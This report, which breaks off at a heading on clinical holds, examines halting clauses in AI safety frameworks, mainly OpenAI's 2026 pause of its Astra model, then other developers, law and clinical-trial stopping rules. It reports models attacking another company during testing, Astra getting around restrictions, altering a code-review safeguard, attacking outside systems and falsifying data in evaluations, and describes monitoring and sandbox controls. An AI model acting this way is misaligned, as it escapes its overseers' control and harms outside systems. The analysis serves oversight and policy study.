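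In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, OpenAI announced that after several days of tests it could not rule out that Astra had Critical capability. It introduced isolated test environments, tighter limits on network access, stronger protection for the model's weights and monitoring of everything Astra did as an agent. It paused only the Astra work that did not yet meet these requirements. When it moved the paused work to more secure environments, it gave priority to safety and alignment research.

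The largest training run stayed on hold longer. OpenAI said on 18 August that it would first do smaller-scale training and evaluations to see how the models behaved. It restarted the run, which was for future versions of Astra, on 28 August. OpenAI was therefore deciding whether to train a successor while the public position on Astra itself was still "cannot rule out".

On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as the most capable model the company had broadly deployed.

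At release, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work, with wider access for vetted defenders to follow. OpenAI also began monitoring outside users' conversations with the kind of system it used internally, which can pause or end a conversation if the model seems to be acting without authorisation. In its technical report on the model's safety, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI concedes that harmful actions can occur before the monitoring intervenes. For some requests made through OpenAI's programming interface, the system can send an alert but cannot pause the conversation automatically.

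### Did "cannot rule out" count as crossing the threshold?

Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group can find that a model has crossed a threshold, find that it has not, or ask for deeper research. "Cannot rule out" is closest to a request for deeper research. The framework does not require a halt during that research. OpenAI must start work on safeguards once a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold, and it must add further safeguards during development even if it only forecasts that a model will reach Critical.

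On a narrow reading, OpenAI did more than it had to. The required halt applies to a model that has reached Critical, and OpenAI had not yet made that finding when it paused work in August. It also paused reinforcement learning on models it had never called Critical.

A broader reading is less favourable to OpenAI. The company treated a possible crossing of the threshold as enough to require its strictest security controls. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required. If the framework's rules for Critical models already applied, they required OpenAI to halt further development, but some Astra training and testing continued.

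Even then, OpenAI could argue that it had specified suitable controls by its 7 August announcement. If those controls met a Critical standard, the halt ended as soon as it began. Outsiders cannot refute this because OpenAI had not published the standard. The narrow reading fits the text somewhat better, but the larger problem is that the text is about equally consistent with a two-month shutdown and with no shutdown.

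The formal finding did not visibly stop anything either. Four days after restarting the large run, OpenAI said in one post that Astra was Critical and that the safeguards were sufficient. It may have reached the two conclusions at different times, but it has not published dates for them.

OpenAI deserves some credit for the classification. The threshold refers to "many" well-defended systems, and OpenAI's own experts reported successful attacks on a browser and an operating system. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the experts found that this version lacked some of the public version's protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, saw it solve 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular observed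 no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI could have used that result to argue that Astra was only High, but it chose the stricter label.

Perez, a law professor, sees loose rules on stopping AI systems as a general problem. Perez surveyed forty instruments for governing AI in the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements to stop a system, and none fully explains when it may restart. Perez argues that people who picture a kill switch overlook the hard questions of which activity someone can interrupt, who has the authority to do so, what evidence justifies a stop and whose knowledge counts.

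OpenAI's framework is clear that the chief executive decides, but it is weaker on evidence and on the extent of the halt. OpenAI may ask outside experts for their opinions but doesn't have to follow them.

Perez's example of a structured reopening is Anthropic's restoration of two models. In June 2026, a US government order led the company to withdraw them from all users. The government pointed to a demonstrated way of bypassing the models' safeguards, and Anthropic restored access in stages after training a classifier to block it. Anthropic disputed whether the order was justified, but the bypass made clear what it had to fix. By contrast, OpenAI's largest run was on hold until there was "more evidence of alignment", and the August post didn't specify how much more.

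### What OpenAI showed before restarting

OpenAI published far more evidence to justify releasing Astra than to justify restarting the large run. For the restart, it wrote only that it had put new safety and security requirements in place. It did not publish separate results from the smaller training runs that were supposed to come first.

One of the new requirements is that any workload that runs code written by a model must use a stronger *sandbox*, a computing environment sealed off from other systems. OpenAI designed the network controls so that a breach of one workload would not, by itself, open a path to the internet or to other internal networks. It also removed shared services that might be vulnerable. These measures fit the July incident well, but OpenAI gave no test results for them in the August post.

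The other main requirement was monitoring. Automated detectors inspect a model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine its actions and available reasoning. If the system identifies a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

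That small rule is better drafted than the framework's halt because it sets a deadline and requires the activity to stop if the evidence is still unclear by then. A similar rule for Astra would have stopped its development on 7 August until OpenAI could show that it was not Critical or that the safeguards were adequate.

OpenAI estimated that its monitoring used about 20 percent as much computation as the activity it monitored. That is a substantial amount and good evidence that the company took the problem seriously, but it doesn't show how many dangerous actions the monitoring would catch. When it released Astra, OpenAI also disclosed that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor because its written reasoning was less likely to reveal misbehaviour.

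The remaining evidence concerns the model's behaviour. OpenAI ran the first four tests below, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, ran the other two.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused forbidden cybersecurity requests disguised to get past its training | 59% | 91.5% |
| Tried to attack decoy systems during very hard security tasks | 56% | 0% |
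| Tried to get around a warning or restriction at work | 64% | 19% |
| Flags for serious misbehaviour in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 | 34 |
| Attacked outside systems in a simulated security test with no stated rule on internet access | Not reported | 60 of 499 runs |
| Did so when the rules more explicitly excluded internet access | Not reported | 2 of 500 runs |

The refusal figures measure how the model responds to malicious users. They matter for the release but have little bearing on the restart, since no malicious user was involved in the July incident. They also leave out the other systems OpenAI uses to block harmful answers.

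The decoy test more closely resembles what went wrong in July. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from a cybersecurity benchmark and planted a second target, which a well-behaved model should leave alone, in the surrounding infrastructure. It ran the test without the safeguards that protect its public products. The OpenAI system card gives Sol's rate as 55.4 percent, slightly below the figure in the earlier post. OpenAI says it did not build training exercises to match this test, although it did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other training tasks.

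A score of zero is far better than 56 percent, but the test covered only two decoy services and cannot prove that the model will never fail elsewhere. OpenAI expanded on this limitation in the system card on 9 September, six days after the release. Its other tests also give reason for caution. In the warnings test, Astra still tried to get around restrictions in 19 percent of cases, mostly in low-stakes situations. In the simulated coding tasks, it once changed a safeguard that prevented staff from deploying unreviewed code.

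### Which criteria came first, and who checked them

OpenAI published its definition of Critical well over a year before applying it to Astra. It had also named suitable types of evidence, such as testers' attempts to defeat the safeguards, but only as examples for High models. It described the isolation and monitoring requirements on 18 August, ten days before the large run restarted. The public therefore knew roughly what safeguards OpenAI was building before the company declared them sufficient.

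OpenAI published its numerical results without pass marks. Under the framework, it is supposed to choose a way of measuring each safeguard and an "efficacy threshold" that the safeguard must reach. In the September post, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 percent of the disguised requests, but not what score would have delayed the release. The framework could not have included a pass mark for the decoy test, which did not exist before the July incident, but OpenAI could have published one on 18 August. If it had promised then to keep the run on hold until Astra attacked the decoys in fewer than, say, one test in a hundred, the result of zero attacks would have shown that Astra met a standard set in advance.

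Before Astra's release, four private companies tried to defeat its safeguards, with more access than an ordinary user has, and found no method that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious failure. Outside tests of the model's own behaviour had more mixed results. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulations, Astra attacked outside systems in 12 percent of runs when nobody had told it whether internet access was allowed. It had not shown this kind of behaviour in OpenAI's decoy test. The institute cautioned that Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and that it did not yet know how much this affected the model's actions.

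Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had only three days to test Astra. Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one test, far less often than its predecessor, but its reasoning also frequently included the possibility that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way, because the testing period was short and Astra so often showed awareness of testing.

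OpenAI did not name any outside body that had approved or reviewed the 28 August restart. Perez reports that METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research had published an independent investigation two days earlier, but it covered how the models behaved during the July incident. The Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation on the release and OpenAI's leadership made the decision, using an internal report that the company published only in summary.

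Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, writes that the Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had in July disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

### The promised new framework

OpenAI had expected to update the Preparedness Framework before it had a Critical model. On 18 August, when Astra was already suspected of being one, OpenAI wrote that it would revise the framework to bring its new safeguards together and better reflect the abilities of future models. Axios reported that the revision had begun.

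No rewritten version appears to have come out by early December. In May, before the pause, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices fit legal requirements in California and the European Union. It left the Preparedness Framework in place as the foundation.

On 18 November, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which explains its safeguards during research, internal use and external release. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI now trains models in environments without an internet connection, and work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. The report also says that when someone orders a research workload to stop, the model's output must end within 35 seconds.

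## Halting clauses at other developers and in law

Google DeepMind and Meta both published new versions of their frontier safety frameworks in April 2026. The main clause in each lets the developer proceed only if certain conditions hold, which is logically equivalent to a promise to stop when they fail. But outsiders can easily miss such a pause, because it begins when someone inside the company withholds an approval.

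### Google DeepMind

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (17 April 2026) sets its main capability thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research done by AI. When a model reaches one, Google decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable "for further development or deployment". It takes into account measures that stop people or the model itself from doing harm with the model's abilities, and security that keeps the model's weights from being stolen or altered.

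For misuse risks, Google requires the first kind only before external release. For AI research, Google also requires it before "high-risk" internal use, such as having the model automate that research. Google does not require it before further development in either case, so security is the only condition on continued training. Google can meet that condition by reaching a recommended level or by judging its security adequate on other grounds, for instance because it matches what other developers apply to similar models. Weak security across the industry would therefore make the condition easier to meet.

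Withholding a model from outsiders is a fairly sensible way to prevent misuse, because they cannot misuse a model they cannot reach. It fits the July 2026 incident at OpenAI less well, since those models attacked another company during an internal test.

Google also sets "alert thresholds" slightly below the critical levels as a safety margin. When a model reaches one, Google assesses it more closely and draws up a response plan. If Google finds that the model is still far from the critical level and its risks are acceptable, the plan may include "updating the alert threshold". That is reasonable if the threshold was badly set, but the framework gives no numbers for these thresholds, so outsiders could not tell a correction from a change made for convenience.

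The first threshold for AI research has the same problem. A model reaches it when Google has used the model to speed up AI development, with progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Google gives no figure for "substantially", whereas Anthropic committed itself to a factor of two. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, but without a figure, nobody outside the company can tell how close it is to the threshold.

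Under Google DeepMind's framework, an unnamed "appropriate governance function" approves deployments. A newsletter analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, considers the new version an improvement overall but calls its one-paragraph governance section thin.

On 30 September 2026, Google withheld Argon, its most powerful model, from the public for the time being, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Under the framework, a small private release can be acceptable when a general one is not, so Google can limit access without stopping any work on the model.

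### Meta

In version 1.1 of its earlier framework, Meta wrote that if a model reached the critical threshold and the company could not mitigate the risk, "we will stop development". Meta omitted those words from the matching sentence in version 2, which it renamed the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* and announced on 8 April in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). Under version 2, Meta will proceed with developing a critical model "only if catastrophic risks are within acceptable levels".

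Meta widened the trigger in the same revision. Version 1.1 covered models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, meaning nobody could carry it out without them. In version 2, a model is also critical if its continued development could "substantially contribute" to such a scenario. This threshold is much lower, so more models should cross it, but Meta now commits to less when they do.

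In one of the new scenarios, AI development speeds up until new abilities appear faster than Meta can evaluate them. Anthropic and Google compare the current pace of progress with the past pace. Meta's comparison is arguably closer to the danger, because fast progress matters most when testing cannot keep up, but it is no easier to measure.

Meta gives two versions of the condition for ending a halt. The summary table requires "acceptable levels" of risk. Under the stricter text below the table, risk assessments must be complete, and Meta must have defined, implemented and validated safeguards that reduce the risk to "moderate or lower". The stricter version would be a usable resumption criterion if someone outside Meta checked the validation.

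A model can also be critical because its deployment would uniquely enable a catastrophe and the risk "cannot be mitigated" in the planned setting. This makes the exit condition hard to apply, because it requires mitigating that same risk. Presumably Meta would have to change the plan, say from publishing the weights to internal use only, or wait for better safeguards.

Meta observes that the access controls a critical model needs are "functionally incompatible with continued active development", because a development team has to work with the model. Applying those controls would therefore pause development. But Meta promises them only as far as they are "technically feasible and commercially practicable", and a company in a close race could judge them commercially impracticable.

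Meta's Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk, who reports to the Chief AI Officer, assign a model's risk level. Meta publishes a report on each major release, including its reasons for going ahead, but it may never publish one on a model stuck in development.

### How the clauses compare

Microsoft's clause is the plainest of the three below. In the text METR surveyed in 2025, Microsoft promises to pause both development and deployment, but it alone judges how large the risk is. xAI's condition on dishonesty sets a number that anyone can check, but it does not apply to training.

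| | Google DeepMind | Meta | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operative words | "acceptable level of residual risk" | "only if catastrophic risks are within acceptable levels" | "a risk we cannot sufficiently mitigate" |
| Trigger | A model reaches a capability threshold and Google does not find the remaining risk acceptable | Continued development could substantially contribute to a catastrophe, or deployment could uniquely enable one that Meta cannot prevent | Microsoft finds such a risk |
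| What stops | Deployment, and development if security is inadequate | Development and deployment | Development and deployment |
| Who decides | An unnamed "governance function", for deployments | The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk | Nobody named in the clause |
| What ends the halt | Google finds the risk acceptable | Validated safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower | Microsoft's safeguards catch up with the risk |

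In each case the developer both declares the halt and ends it.

### The grades of December 2025

Researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, graded twelve frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, using a standard drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Under this standard, a developer should choose one measure of how dangerous a model is and another of how well its safeguards work, then specify how well the safeguards must work at each level of danger. The developer should also commit to pausing development or deployment if it cannot meet that requirement, and to resuming only once it has sufficient controls.

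The researchers scored each of the twelve frameworks as a percentage on 65 weighted criteria, and published a quotation, their reasoning and a suggested improvement for all 780 scores. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere lowest at 8, and the median was 18. All twelve scored below 25 percent on stating how much risk the company would tolerate, which any pause trigger ultimately depends on.

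The study found that most developers' halting clauses use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", and that it is often unclear who has the final say or a veto. Several developers also measure their risk against their competitors', which the researchers warn could lower standards across the industry. Google's security condition still works this way.

The researchers gave half marks to a version of Meta's halting clause that Meta has since replaced. Version 2 includes somewhat more on containment, one of the details they had found missing, but its commitment to stop is less clear.

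Scores are low partly because the criteria are demanding, and the researchers allow that low scores may be natural in so young a field. Their more informative figure is 54 percent, the score of a hypothetical company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion. For each of those practices, at least one developer has accepted the wording, but it is unclear whether a single company would accept all of them at once. The grades cover only what companies have written down, so a framework can score well even if its owner ignores it.

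### California makes the promise enforceable

A law could fix that last problem by making developers keep their commitments. Senate Bill 53 requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework (California Legislature, 2025). The framework must describe the thresholds the developer uses, but the law does not set any. Under this law, California can enforce a pause only if the developer has promised one.

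California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a developer to review its framework every year and to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days of making a "material modification". The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that the law does not define "material modification". A company could therefore raise a threshold, train a model past the old level the next day, and publish its justification four weeks later without missing the deadline.

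The SaferAI study gives the maximum fine as $1 million per violation of a developer's own framework, and says it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation. OpenAI wrote of "great cost" when it tightened its security in the summer, and a fine of that size is unlikely to outweigh the cost of holding back a frontier model for long. The law also discourages precise drafting. A precise promise is easy to break and easy to prove broken, so the developers that write the best clauses are the most exposed to fines. This would give a cautious company lawyer a reason to suggest dropping the word "stop", as Meta did, though there is no evidence that this is why Meta dropped it.

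The first public accusation came in February 2026, when Fortune (2026) reported a watchdog group's claim that OpenAI had broken the law with its GPT-5.3-Codex model. OpenAI said it had complied, and the state attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

*California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law did not apply to its more serious test, the attack on Hugging Face that July. Governor Gavin Newsom had earlier vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both the law and SB 1047, called the narrower coverage a mistake.

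On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the attack, relying on older law. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) cites the state's statutes on unfair competition and public nuisance. The state alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to the complaint as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

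California seeks a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the total would be 80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000, though it could count violations quite differently. More importantly, California wants a court order making OpenAI end the alleged unlawful practices and remove the danger to the public. If California wins, a court could decide which tests must stop and what OpenAI must fix before they resume. Under SB 53, nobody can impose such requirements unless the developer has first promised to follow them.

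### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have written a vague trigger into law by barring developers from deploying a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and in March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it into line with California's law, which has no such ban. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the change.

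Large developers must still implement, publish and follow their own frameworks, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Hochul's office announced fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. New York's one real addition is a regulator, the Department of Financial Services, with broad power to write rules. It could in principle specify what a framework must contain, including how a developer may change it.

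Illinois has also enacted a law built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends this approach as the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that a law should first produce evidence, since legislators who act early may entrench bad rules and those who wait may leave the public exposed. This is Fischer's argument for discretion applied to legislatures. It is a good reason not to write a capability threshold into a statute in 2025, but a weaker reason for letting developers change their own thresholds without notice, since a notice period doesn't depend on knowing which threshold is right.

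### The European Union

The EU's Code of Practice comes closer to containing its own trigger. Signing is voluntary, but it is a recognised way for a developer to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Signatories may develop, release or use a model only if they find its risks acceptable. Otherwise the default is to halt, even for developers that would not have chosen to include such a clause. Each developer still defines "acceptable". METR (2025) published an example framework based mainly on the Code, with placeholders for developers to fill in.

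Signatories must send the EU's AI Office an updated framework within five business days of confirming it, with a record of what changed and why. That deadline is shorter than California's 30 days, but signatories can still change the framework before they report it.

The EU AI Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The European Commission can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Under the Act's timetable, these enforcement powers began in August 2026. They apply to models on the European market and would be much harder to use against a model still in training in California.

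### The federal position

US federal policy has so far targeted the state laws more than the developers. On 11 December 2025, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard". Eleven months later, Singer and colleagues still described the federal government as grappling with the questions California had tried to answer.

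An order led Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026. It took effect without the company's agreement, which no clause in any developer's framework can do.

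## Stopping rules in clinical trials

Most halting clauses in AI frameworks let the developer see the results before deciding whether they are bad enough to stop. Medical researchers have long faced a similar temptation, because a team that watches its results come in can end a trial when the new drug looks best. Statisticians responded with stopping rules that the team writes down before seeing any data. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also has a procedure for restarting trials it has halted.

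In a typical trial, doctors assign patients at random to a new treatment or to a control group, which receives a placebo or the usual treatment. The *sponsor*, often the drug's manufacturer, is responsible for the trial. Results arrive over months or years, so an *interim analysis*, done before the trial ends, can spare patients a harmful drug or get a good one to the public sooner.

### Why repeated testing misleads

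Even if a treatment does nothing, chance will produce some difference between the groups. Researchers usually call a difference significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large in no more than 5 percent of trials. That figure assumes a single test. If a team tests the accumulating data several times and stops at the first significant result, chance alone will produce a significant difference in more than 5 percent of trials.

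Repeatedly testing a trial's data as they accumulate raises the chance of a false positive. According to *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978), if a treatment has no effect, two tests at the 5 percent level produce a false positive 8 percent of the time, five tests 14 percent and a hundred tests 37 percent. Five independent experiments would give 23 percent (1 − 0.95⁵). The figure within one trial is lower because each test reuses the data from earlier patients.

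Pocock also surveyed the organisers of 40 cancer trials. Thirty-three had already analysed their results early, but 22 of the 38 who answered a question about stopping rules had none.

### Boundaries fixed in advance

The usual remedy is to require stronger evidence at each look. Statisticians measure the evidence with a *z-score*, the difference between the groups divided by its standard error (roughly, the amount by which chance typically shifts it). In a single test at the 5 percent level, a z-score beyond 1.96 in either direction is significant. A *group-sequential* design sets a boundary higher than 1.96 at each of several looks to keep the chance of a false positive over the whole trial at 5 percent.

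Pocock's boundary is the same at every look. The statisticians O'Brien and Fleming proposed one that starts very high and falls with each look. For five equally spaced looks, their boundary at look *k* is 2.04 × √(5/*k*) (DeMets and Lan, 1994, *Interim Analysis*).

| Look | No correction | Pocock | O'Brien-Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.96 | 2.41 | 4.56 |
| 2 | 1.96 | 2.41 | 3.23 |
| 3 | 1.96 | 2.41 | 2.63 |
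| 4 | 1.96 | 2.41 | 2.28 |
| 5 | 1.96 | 2.41 | 2.04 |

An O'Brien-Fleming trial almost never stops at the first look, because stopping requires a z-score beyond 4.56, which chance alone would produce about five times in a million. Its last boundary is close to the 1.96 used in a trial with a single analysis. A Pocock trial can stop early more easily than an O'Brien-Fleming trial but needs a stronger result at the end.

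The choice of boundary can determine whether a result counts as significant. Pocock applied his method to a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma, with five looks at the data. At the last look, tumours had shrunk in 31 of 59 patients on one combination and 23 of 67 on the other, which gives a z-score of 2.06. That falls short of Pocock's boundary but just passes O'Brien and Fleming's. A team that chose between the two methods after seeing the data could have reported whichever conclusion it preferred.

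### Alpha spending

Both methods assume that the team knows how many times it will look at the data and spaces those looks evenly. The Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial (BHAT) tested the drug propranolol in 3,837 people who had recently had a heart attack. Its monitoring board used O'Brien-Fleming boundaries for seven planned meetings, but it met by the calendar, and the number of deaths between meetings varied, which broke the assumption of even spacing. This problem led DeMets and Lan to develop a more flexible method.

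They treat the total false-positive risk, α (alpha), as a budget. Before the trial, the team chooses a *spending function* α(*t*), which gives the share of the budget it may have used once a fraction *t* of the expected data has arrived. The function starts at zero and ends at the full budget, here 0.05. At look *k*, the team sets the boundary *c*ₖ so that, for a useless treatment,

P(|Z₁| ≥ c₁ or |Z₂| ≥ c₂ or … or |Zₖ| ≥ cₖ) = α(tₖ).

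Here Z₁ to Zₖ are the z-scores at looks 1 to k. The team needs to fix only the function, not the number or dates of the looks.

A software manual, *Programs for Computing Group Sequential Boundaries Using the Lan-DeMets Method* (1996), applies this method to the BHAT data, though the trial itself did not use it. The boundaries below use the simplest spending function, α(*t*) = 0.05*t*. The planners had expected 628 deaths by the end of the trial, and 56 people had died by the first meeting, so *t* = 56/628 = 0.089. The false-positive probability allowed at that meeting was 0.05 × 0.089 = 0.0045. A z-score beyond 2.84 has that probability if the drug has no effect, so the first boundary is 2.84. The observed score was 1.68, so the trial would have continued. Later boundaries need a computer because each analysis includes the data from earlier ones.

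| Meeting | Deaths | *t* | Budget available so far | Boundary | Observed z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 1979 | 56 | 0.089 | 0.0045 | 2.84 | 1.68 |
| October 1979 | 77 | 0.123 | 0.0061 | 2.97 | 2.24 |
| March 1980 | 126 | 0.201 | 0.0100 | 2.79 | 2.37 |
| October 1980 | 177 | 0.282 | 0.0141 | 2.72 | 2.30 |
| April 1981 | 247 | 0.393 | 0.0197 | 2.61 | 2.34 |
| October 1981 | 318 | 0.506 | 0.0253 | 2.54 | 2.82 |

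Without any correction, the trial would have stopped two years earlier, in October 1979. Propranolol did reduce deaths, so the extra caution left the patients on placebo without an effective drug for longer.

Other spending functions save more of the budget for later. One that imitates O'Brien and Fleming's boundaries is α(*t*) = 2 − 2Φ(*z*/√*t*), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and *z* is the value that makes the function end at the full budget. If a team gives each direction half the budget, 0.025, *z* is 2.24. Halfway through the trial, the function allows only 0.0015 in each direction, which puts the boundary at 2.96. *A randomized control trial to compare mortality*, a report on blood transfusions for cancer patients in Uganda, gives the same boundary for its halfway look.

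A committee could exploit this flexibility by calling extra meetings when the results approach a boundary. DeMets and Lan report that even doubling the frequency of looks barely changes the false-positive rate with the usual functions, although someone who tried hard enough to abuse the method could double the rate. The method is also vulnerable to errors in the forecast used as the denominator of *t*. Later data suggested a total of about 400 deaths in BHAT rather than 628, which would have made *t* at the last meeting 0.8 and released much more of the budget.

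### The data monitoring committee

In many large trials, an independent *data monitoring committee* reviews the interim results. The FDA's draft guidance *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024) describes how these committees should work. US rules require a committee only for certain emergency research done without patients' consent, but the FDA strongly recommends one whenever patients risk death or serious illness.

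The sponsor usually appoints and pays the members of the data monitoring committee. They should have no other continuing financial relationship with the sponsor or its direct competitors, and no other role in the trial. Most are experienced trial researchers or doctors in the relevant specialty, and at least one should be a biostatistician. A trial with unusually high risks may add a medical ethicist. The FDA considers people with well-known strong views on the treatment unsuitable, even if they have no financial interest in it.

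The sponsor stays *blind* during the trial, meaning it does not see how the treatment and control groups compare. A separate statistician prepares the comparison and presents it to the committee in a closed session. Showing the sponsor results labelled only A and B would not keep it blind, because the FDA treats any comparison by group as unblinded.

A sponsor that knew its drug was performing poorly could change who enrols, how staff conduct the trial or how they analyse the results. Blinding the sponsor to interim results also lets it respond to outside events. If another company publishes worrying results for a similar drug, a blinded sponsor can alter its own trial without raising suspicion that it is rescuing a failing one.

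The committee works under a written charter that sets out the questions it must answer, the recommendations it can make, who votes, when it meets, which analyses it will see and how it will keep them confidential. Every member must agree to the charter before the first interim analysis, and ideally before the first patient enrols. The FDA can ask to see the charter in advance and can request the committee's records after the trial.

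Stopping for harm usually takes less evidence than stopping for benefit. Wrongly stopping a trial of a safe drug delays a possible treatment, but waiting for conclusive proof of harm exposes patients to a drug that may be killing them. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, as DeMets and Lan recount, drugs meant to suppress irregular heartbeats proved unexpectedly harmful. The trial stopped when fewer than 10 percent of the expected events had occurred. The FDA allows for exceptions, for instance when a drug seems to be working and the committee needs a more precise estimate of its side effects to weigh against the benefit.

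### When judgment overrides the boundary

A clinical trial does not stop automatically when it crosses a stopping boundary, unlike a nuclear reactor that reaches its shutdown limit. *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* (Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner, 2023) advises committees to treat interim results as generally non-binding guidelines. The committee then makes a recommendation, and the sponsor decides.

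In BHAT, the z-score of 2.82 at the sixth meeting exceeded the O'Brien-Fleming boundary of 2.23. The board still debated at length whether to stop, because stopping would leave open whether patients should take the drug for five years or more. It decided that the results had to become public.

In the Coronary Drug Project, a heart disease trial of the late 1960s and early 1970s, researchers relied on judgment over the stopping rule when they halted treatment on safety grounds, even though none of the primary outcomes had reached significance. A committee might also continue a trial after the results cross a stopping boundary, as in DeMets and Lan's example of a drug that delays the onset of AIDS but seems to increase deaths.

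This discretion does not make it easier to sell a useless drug. If a committee stops a trial before the boundary is crossed, the sponsor cannot claim a significant benefit, and continuing past the boundary lowers the risk of a false positive. In the AI frameworks, by contrast, a developer can use its discretion to go ahead.

Some charters combine a number with a verbal standard. *Tranexamic acid for the prevention of postpartum bleeding in women with anaemia*, the analysis plan for the WOMAN-2 trial, requires "proof beyond reasonable doubt" before the committee reveals results to the trial's leaders. According to the plan, no purely mathematical rule can define that standard, but the committee would generally need a difference of at least three standard errors. The 2023 open letter on AI used almost the same phrase without a number.

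### Do trials that stop early exaggerate?

A trial stops early for benefit when its results look unusually good, and part of that may be luck. *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects* (Bassler, Briel and colleagues, 2010) compared 91 trials that had stopped early for benefit with 424 trials on the same questions that had not, to measure this effect.

Relative risk is the risk of a bad outcome in the treated group divided by the risk in the control group. On average, the relative risk in trials stopped early was 0.71 times that in full-length trials. If the full-length trials found that a drug reduced risk by 20 percent, the early-stopped ones would typically report a reduction of about 43 percent. For 39 of the 63 questions studied, the full-length trials together found no significant benefit.

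The gap was largest in trials with fewer than 500 outcome events, such as deaths or heart attacks. Once the researchers accounted for the number of events, having a formal stopping rule made no significant difference. A stopping rule limits the chance of declaring a useless drug effective, but it does not correct the reported effect size.

Several statisticians objected in *Bias and Trials Stopped Early for Benefit* (2010), an exchange of letters in the same journal. They mainly criticized Bassler and colleagues for sorting the trials by their results. Trials stop early because they show large effects, so they will show larger effects than the rest even if the whole body of trials is unbiased. Susan Ellenberg, David DeMets and Thomas Fleming accepted that early-stopped trials tend to overestimate benefits, but pointed out that statisticians can adjust for this. They thought overestimation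 was a poor reason to keep giving patients an inferior treatment when lives were at stake.

The criticism of the comparison is sound, and 0.71 probably overstates the problem. When Bassler and colleagues compared the early-stopped trials with all trials, including the early-stopped ones, the ratio was 0.85. In their reply, they acknowledged that the best figure might lie anywhere between 0.71 and 0.85. Even at 0.85, early-stopped trials substantially exaggerate a drug's benefits for a doctor weighing them against its side effects.

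### Restarting after a clinical hold

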